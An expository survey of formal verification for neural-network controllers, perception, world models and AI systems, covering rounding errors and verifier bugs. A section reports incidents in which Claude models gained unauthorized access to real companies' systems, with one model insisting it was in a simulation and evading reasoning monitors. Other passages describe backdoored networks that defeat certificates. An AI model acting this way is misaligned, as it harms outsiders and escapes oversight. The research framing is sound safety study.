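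Akinwande and colleagues ran the verification on a different task, in which a car has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing GAN that produces gray images, they resolved every cell, whereas Cai and colleagues had left 38 percent unresolved. With their own color generator, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found collisions in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which they had not yet analyzed. Most of the collisions provide little information about the controller, because the benchmark's car can slow down by at most 7.9 m/s² and no controller could stop it in time from about 32 percent of the starting states.

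Akinwande and colleagues' model is broader than reality in one respect, because it allows the lighting to change at every step, 20 times a second. They kept the lighting constant during each simulated drive. The extra behaviors make the proof harder but leave it sound. The model may also leave out some real behaviors, and the proof can't rule this out. The training images came from a simulator, and the researchers state that no formal guarantee connects their image generator to the camera it replaces.

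The need for a proof also affected the choice of perception network. The benchmark's original network, which uses attention, misjudges the distance by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for a convolutional network that is much easier to verify. In about ten hours of GPU computation, 120 cells were verified with the convolutional network and 10 with the original.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) describe how the image changes with the state as a series of geometric transformations, instead of using a learned generator. A verifier can bound these transformations, and the paper proves that the method is sound. The proof covers only the modeled visual changes. Katz and colleagues point out that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric mapping from state to image.

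### Counting the network's mistakes

Another option is to ignore the images and model only the mistakes that the perception network makes. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, the 24-layer network in an experimental taxiing system from Boeing. They ran it on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it confused one state with another. These are the counts for the aircraft's heading:

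| True heading | Network's answer: straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network recognizes a left heading 96 percent of the time but a right heading only 52 percent, possibly because of the camera's position. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned these frequencies into a Markov chain and used a model checker to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size and takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

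The answer is a probability instead of a worst-case guarantee, and its accuracy depends on the counts. In 2,101 images with a left heading, the network never output "right", so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. The data show only that the true rate is below about 0.14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final probability, but they left out transitions they never observed, and the computation was too slow to go beyond four steps.

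The chain also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. The network reads a straight heading as "left" in 30 percent of images. If these mistakes were independent, four in a row would happen less than 1 percent of the time. But if a low sun causes them, the same mistake could recur while the sun stays low, and the true figure could be as high as 30 percent. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces this problem by dividing the images into bright and dark and building a separate table for each.

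Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images the aircraft meets in operation come from the same distribution as the dataset. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how likely it is that a model remains valid in a new environment. Their method has three steps:

1. Record runs in a known environment and calculate a confidence interval for each error rate.
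2. Have a model checker find β, the highest probability of failure that any error rates within those intervals allow.
3. Record runs in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to calculate 1 − γ, the probability that its error rates lie within the intervals too.

The resulting guarantee is that, with probability 1 − γ, the system in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals make the new environment more likely to fit the model but allow a higher probability of failure. This is the same trade-off as with the cart's slip. The method also needs data from the new environment, so it can't provide a guarantee for weather that nobody has recorded.

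### Assuming the worst about each estimate

A worst-case proof needs a limit on the perception error. Suppose the cart measures its distance to the wall with a camera that can be off by up to E meters. An error of E moves the cart up to E/2 meters too far, and with 10 cm of slip the cart can come as close to the wall as 0.8 − E meters. The cart is therefore safe for any E below 0.8.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) work backward from the safety requirement for a car that keeps to its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They divide the possible states into regions and fit a linear function to the perception network's typical output in each region, which accounts for systematic errors. They then draw the largest ball around that typical output that excludes every output that could make the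 system unsafe. A program checker confirms that the controller's code keeps the system safe for every output in the balls.

Hsieh and colleagues count how many of the real network's test outputs fall inside the balls, but they do not try to prove that its outputs always will. In some conditions more than 90 percent fell inside, while in other parts of the state space the match was poor. They warn against reading the percentage as the probability that the car is safe, since nobody knows how the test conditions relate to those on real roads.

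Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, start from the data instead and apply their method to the taxiing aircraft. They assume that the estimate equals the true state plus a bounded error. The method treats the errors as the moves of an opponent trying to force the aircraft off the runway, and it computes all the states from which the opponent can succeed within 20 seconds. From any other state, the aircraft stays on the runway for those 20 seconds, whatever the sequence of errors within the bound.

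Lin and colleagues took the bounds from the network's errors on simulated images. With bounds that cover 99.68 percent of those errors, an aircraft that starts on the centerline and heads straight is safe. With bounds that cover 99.7 percent, the opponent wins against the same controller, although other controller settings still pass. They note that one can always choose bounds wide enough to include every error that will occur in operation, though this makes the analysis more conservative. That approach fails for this controller, because even the errors they had already observed are too large for a proof.

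The missing 0.32 percent adds up over a run. If the aircraft takes one image per second and the large errors occur independently, about 6 percent of 20-second runs will contain at least one such error. Most of those runs would probably end well, since one bad estimate is much less severe than 20 seconds of the worst possible estimates, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

Worst-case analysis finds failures that random testing misses. Lin and colleagues also analyzed a lunar rover that navigates in the dark. The bound on its position error grows by 10 cm per second until it turns on its headlights. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state, but these runs missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found. The analysis also gives the longest time the rover can safely drive with its lights off to save energy.

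Each approach to modeling the camera thus depends on a claim that only data can support. Katz and colleagues make a claim about which images can occur, Păsăreanu and colleagues about how often the network errs, and Lin and colleagues about how large its errors get. The claim about error size is probably the easiest to monitor in operation. An aircraft with an accurate second sensor can continuously compare the network's position estimate with the sensor's and stop when they differ too much, but it has no simple way to check whether a generator could have produced the current image.

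### World models for general agents

An agent that runs a laboratory or a business acts on people, markets and living things, which are far harder to model than a runway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying such agents with a verifier, a safety specification and a world model, the paper's term for the environment model.

The proposal doesn't require the world model to be a complete simulation. The model can leave details open, as a slip bound does, and has to be right only about matters that bear on the specification. For example, proving that a robot never leaves a fenced yard doesn't require predicting what the people in the yard will say. Experts can also read and dispute an explicit model, and test it against data, before anyone relies on it. During operation, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand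 control to a simple backup system if they diverge.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that testing becomes less reliable as AI systems get better at finding weaknesses that the testers missed. A valid proof doesn't have this problem, because no amount of intelligence makes a mathematically impossible action possible. An untrusted AI can search for the proof, as long as a small, well-understood program checks the result.

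The main objection is that nobody has the world models these proofs require. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules that a prover could work from, and even with such rules, a proof would need accurate data about the current state of the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that one class of proposals would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

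Over-approximation partly addresses this objection. A proof that a laboratory robot never opens a sealed cabinet needs a model of the robot and the lock, but not of microbiology. A verifier can also handle uncertain starting conditions by starting from a set of possible states. In an unstable system, however, that set soon grows too large to be useful. If differences double at every step, an uncertainty of 1 mm grows to more than a kilometer in 20 steps.

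The objection is much stronger when the harm works through biology. Suppose an agent designs new drugs and the specification forbids any that would injure a patient. A model that is certain to contain everything an unfamiliar molecule might do in the body will include killing the patient, so the verifier can never approve a new drug. A narrower model would allow proofs, but the only reason to trust it would be experiments like those drug companies already run. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can be wide enough to contain reality and still narrow enough to exclude the harm. That seems achievable for locks, fences and payment limits, but nobody has shown how to do it for the effects of a new molecule or a persuasive message.

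Supporters of formal methods reply that the limited use of these methods so far is weak evidence about the future, because AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that they were right about the effort required. But people had already written down exactly how the processor in those proofs should behave, whereas how far a wheel slips has to be measured, however good the prover is. AI could also propose environment models and run more experiments to test them, which might help a great deal, but checking that a model matches the world would still require measurement.

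Chip design suggests some further caution, because designers have exact models of their own products and still tend to use formal proofs for the smaller blocks and randomized simulation for the complete design. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but the speaker doesn't consider this a substitute for AI safety work, partly because systems restricted in this way would struggle to compete with generally capable AI.

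### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the Safeguarded AI program, whose first director was David Dalrymple, to try to put these ideas into practice. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current thesis, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that frontier AI can have real economic impact in business- and safety-critical domains.

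ARIA (2025) explained in November why it had abandoned a major part of that plan. It had been about to choose a team to develop the machine learning for the program's workflow, but stopped shortly before applications closed. The last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that the program's leaders expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team. They also thought they would probably not have selected anyone.

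Dalrymple has since become a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program now aims to build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and demonstrate their value in cybersecurity. The contracts in its first technical area continue unchanged. ARIA issued a call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on May 20, 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* application page from August describes quarterly reviews that will fund a small number of projects, and possibly none in a given round.

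ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI. The change also moves the program to cybersecurity, where environment models are easier to come by because much of what surrounds a piece of software is other software with exact rules. Success there would be good evidence that AI can produce useful proofs at scale, but much weaker evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of a hospital or an economy.

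### A sealed network that was open

People can be wrong about the environment even when it consists entirely of computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The exercises were meant to run without an internet connection, and the instructions told the models they had none, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

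Nobody had issued a certificate for these exercises, but suppose a verifier had tried to prove that nothing the language model does can affect a computer outside the exercise. In a network model with no link to the outside, this claim is true for any language model, so the verifier could have proved it immediately while treating the language model as unknown. The proof would have been correct for that network model, but the exercises would still have harmed outsiders. If the network model had included a possible link to the internet, the proof would have failed, and the engineers would have had to block the link or restrict what the language model could do with it.

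Other protections depended on the same assumption. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released products have. This is standard for such tests and makes sense if the network is sealed. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed this case because they accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Extra layers of protection help much less when a single false assumption can disable several of them.

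Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. It also faults the models for recklessness and biased reasoning, and argues that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. Anthropic's first scan for the incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. It then widened the search to 481 million.

Checking the assumption beforehand would have been much easier than validating a model of a camera. Before each exercise, a short program could try to reach several outside addresses and cancel the exercise if any of them answered. If none answered, some route might still be open, but a single answer would show that the environment model was wrong.

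## Whether the deployed system is the one that was verified

A certificate also depends on its fifth premise, that the deployed program computes what the verified model computes. For neural networks this is almost never exactly true, because verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, while a computer stores a limited number of digits and so rounds after nearly every operation.

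According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), a user of abstract interpretation has to trust only the concrete semantics, the mathematical definition of what the program does. Every later step is sound relative to that definition. In practice, the guarantee can fail if the definition uses real arithmetic but the program rounds, or if the verifier itself has bugs.

### Why the order of a sum matters

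Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) and 16,777,218, but not the number between them, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of adding three numbers then depends on the order:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Double precision gives 1 both times, but has the same problem with larger numbers.

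Neural networks compute long sums, and the software rarely fixes their order. A processor with many cores splits a sum into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and combines the results. The split depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the machine processes together). On some machines the order even varies from run to run.

DeepZ and DeepPoly round their bounds outward so that they contain both the exact result and the rounded result of adding in the verifier's order. Adding in a different order can give a result outside those bounds. Suppose a network computes 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 in single precision. Every step is exact from left to right, so the verifier's range contains only 2. A computer that starts with 16,777,216 and adds the ones separately loses both to rounding, so it gets 0 after the subtraction.

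*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that interval arithmetic, zonotopes and linear bounds can all fail in this way if the deployed program may add numbers in any order. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

### Networks designed to break their certificates

Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding can make a verified network violate its certificate. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision. Their own attacks can also exploit the order of operations.

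They started with a classifier for handwritten digits and added a unit that computes a sum like the ones above. The result depends on the machine's precision or the order in which it adds, and certain results activate a backdoor that changes the predicted digit. The classifier is right 98.11 percent of the time with the backdoor off and 0.11 percent with it on. The table shows the accuracy of one such network in two machine learning libraries, PyTorch and Flux.

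| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In three of the four rows, changing the batch size turns the backdoor on or off.

All eight verifiers in the experiment caught the backdoor in this network, because its sum is easy to bound. With a harder sum, four of them missed the backdoor for at least some images. With the hardest sum, all eight did, although that backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments tested. All eight also missed a backdoor that depends on precision and activates reliably. That failure is the most worrying in practice, since a developer can easily verify a network in double precision and then deploy it in single precision.

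The experiment doesn't show how often an honestly trained network violates its certificate. Rounding normally changes the outputs very slightly, so it mainly threatens properties that hold by a tiny margin. The attacks matter most when a company verifies a network from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the supplier may know which machines the company uses.

### Repairs and their costs

If the deployed computer always adds numbers in the same known order, the verifier can follow that order and the machine's rounding rules. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is then sound for the deployed network. But the certificate covers only that configuration, and a new processor, a library update or a different batch size can invalidate it. The operator also can't use a faster order of addition.

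Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem by storing every number as a whole multiple of a small unit. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, as long as no intermediate result is too large for the format. Converting a network to fixed-point arithmetic changes its weights, so the engineer has to verify the converted network.

A verifier could also allow for every order at once. By a standard result in numerical analysis, a computer that rounds to the nearest number and adds n numbers in any order is off by at most

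(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for single precision. In the example with four numbers this comes to about 6. The range widens from exactly 2 to between −4 and 8, which includes the 0 that the verifier missed. The cost is precision. For 1,000 numbers of size 1 the allowance is already 0.06, and the verifier needs another one in every layer. Finding the true extremes over all orders would give tighter bounds, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard.

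### Language models on a server

A company that serves a language model usually processes many users' requests in one batch, so the batch size depends on how busy the service is. Even if a model has no backdoor that detects batch size, a different batch size can change a word in its response by changing how the calculations round. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding and scores "yes" at 14.001 and "no" at 14.000. A rounding difference of 0.002 can put "no" first, and the model then continues from "no" instead. A single run is therefore enough to check a greedy response only if the server reproduces that run exactly.

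For sampled responses, a certificate can include an allowance for rounding error. If rounding changes each token's score by at most δ, it changes the token's softmax probability by a factor of at most e^(2δ), and the total probability of any set of texts with up to T tokens by a factor of at most e^(2δT). With δ = 0.001, a 5 percent bound on the probability of harm becomes 5.3 percent for 32 tokens and 37 percent for 1,000. BEAVER has no such allowance, which is one reason to treat its verdicts near the threshold with caution. Adding one would require a proven value of δ, obtained by bounding the rounding error through the whole transformer.

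Quantization is a bigger change because it alters the network itself, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. If it changes each of 1,000 weights by 0.01 and their inputs are all 1, the weighted sum can change by 10. A certificate for the original weights therefore doesn't cover the quantized model. The direct solution is to verify the quantized version. VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express the claim that two networks give nearly the same outputs, but current verifiers can't prove this for a large language model.

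Certificates that treat the language model as unknown don't have this problem, because they hold for any text the model might output. Batching and quantization may make the agent less useful but can't invalidate the guarantee.

### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and a bug in it can produce a false proof even when the theory behind it is correct. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the 2023 verification competition. A tool called Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's perfect score in 2026, which still needs confirmation, is on the same benchmark. ACT checks whether sampled runs of a network stay inside its computed bounds, but this can miss errors because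 it tests only those runs.

To expose such bugs, Zhou and colleagues trained small networks with planted counterexamples. One part of the training makes the network misclassify a chosen input by a small margin, and the other makes it resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every planted counterexample that a much stronger attack could find, which left 206 in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network classifies correctly. The search regions extend 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction, so the counterexamples are very hard to find by trial and error. The benchmark also includes instances with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

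Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned false proofs on two networks with average pooling, an operation that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. When they split on ReLUs, each tool "proved" all ten false properties of these networks. Both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which computed wrong bounds without warning whenever the window moved by a step other than its own width. Agreement between the two verifiers was weak evidence because they shared this faulty code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

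The 2023 version of Marabou also gave false proofs, for one network with tanh units and for 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in its connection to the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supports the vision transformers.

Rounding can also cause errors in a verifier's own calculations. Szász and colleagues ran an older attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in optimization solvers, and it caused three of the verifiers they tested to give wrong results.

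### How the competition judges wrong answers

The competition has since adopted SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any "proved" verdict probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version seems to also include true properties, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on that version, and alpha-beta-CROWN received one.

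Penalties are a poor measure of unsoundness, however. The regular track had 1,135 penalties in 2026, but these include penalties for missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 of them, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. In the 2024 competition, NeuralSAT and CORA gave correct answers but lost points for their output format, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

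Rounding makes a claimed counterexample hard to judge, because the same input may violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 organizers ran each submitted input with fixed software versions on a CPU. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct and could show that another tool's proof was false. If the output only came within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool still got full points, but the result didn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the software.

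### Checking proofs with a second program

A "violated" verdict is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. Most verifiers provide no comparable evidence for a "proved" verdict. A proof-producing verifier outputs a proof that a smaller and simpler program can check.

The two-input network from the section on abstractions shows how this could work. One proof that its output y is always at least x₁ uses a set of multipliers for each case. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes one line of arithmetic per case. The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every input. The proof has one entry per case, so it will have a million entries if branch and bound needs a million cases.

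Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof production works only for particular verifiers, so it can't be used to test the others. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every competitor as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, whose code an AI wrote. However, a checked proof that assumes real arithmetic still doesn't cover a network that rounds its calculations.

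Another approach is to prove each abstract transformer sound before the verifier uses it. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, have a language model propose transformers in a small specialized language. An automated prover then either shows that a proposal is sound for every abstract input or returns a counterexample. If every proposal fails, the system measures how far each is from being sound and gives the closest one back to the language model with its counterexample.

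Gu and colleagues' main example is HardSigmoid, a function that equals x/6 + ½ between −3 and 3, 0 below that range and 1 above it. An unsound transformer might use x/6 + ½ as a lower bound everywhere. This works for inputs up to 3, but at x = 4 the bound is about 1.17 and the function is only 1. A proof for all inputs rules out this error, which tests on small inputs would miss. They report that the literature had no DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid that was sound for all inputs, and that their system found one.

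The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because the prover rejects unsound proposals. Users still have to trust the prover, the definition of each operation, and the compiler that turns the transformer into a program. The proofs also use real numbers, so they don't solve the rounding problem.

### Aircraft braking and component wear

Aviation is a natural place to look for certified networks because Airbus already used Astrée on its flight control software. An aircraft computer can also run a fixed program on fixed hardware, which makes the exact order of operations easier to follow than on a busy server.

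In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban analyzes a network that warns pilots when a landing might overrun the runway. Such a network replaces a slower calculation of the braking distance. The network in the worked example, which Urban calls a toy, has 12 ReLUs and advises the pilot either to land or to go around based on six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope.

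The network's advice shouldn't change when only the altitude changes, but the analysis found two inputs that differ only in altitude and lead to different advice. A more precise method can also be faster. In one setting, interval arithmetic analyzed 84.4 percent of the input space in 65 seconds, while the more precise DeepPoly analyzed all of it in under three seconds. The study is about a method and doesn't describe an approved product.

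The three convolutional networks from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, are larger and closer to a real application. They estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings during flight. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable when sensor readings change by 5 to 40 percent, and others require it to move in the right direction as readings shift. Seven tools solved all 62 instances in the 2026 competition. Collins describes the benchmark as a realistic use case for future avionics, so these results are not approval of a product either.

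Collins says new products based on machine learning need high-assurance design and verification to be approved by certification authorities. In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a technical report on formal methods for machine learning. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE also set out to write a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning. Any such guidance has to address the installed program as well as the mathematical network, because a proof about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

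### What a frontier model's system card could certify

No current verifier can soundly certify the behavior of the most capable language models across all prompts. Verifiers can handle a complete transformer only if it is tiny, and BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time. A developer therefore can't justifiably claim such a certificate in a system card, the document it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

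A developer could publish narrower guarantees, such as a bound for a particular prompt or a proof about the software that executes tool calls. For a bound on the model's output, the system card would have to name the exact weights, quantization, sampling settings, hardware and software, and state how much variation between batches the bound allows. The developer would have to recheck the certificate whenever it changed its servers.
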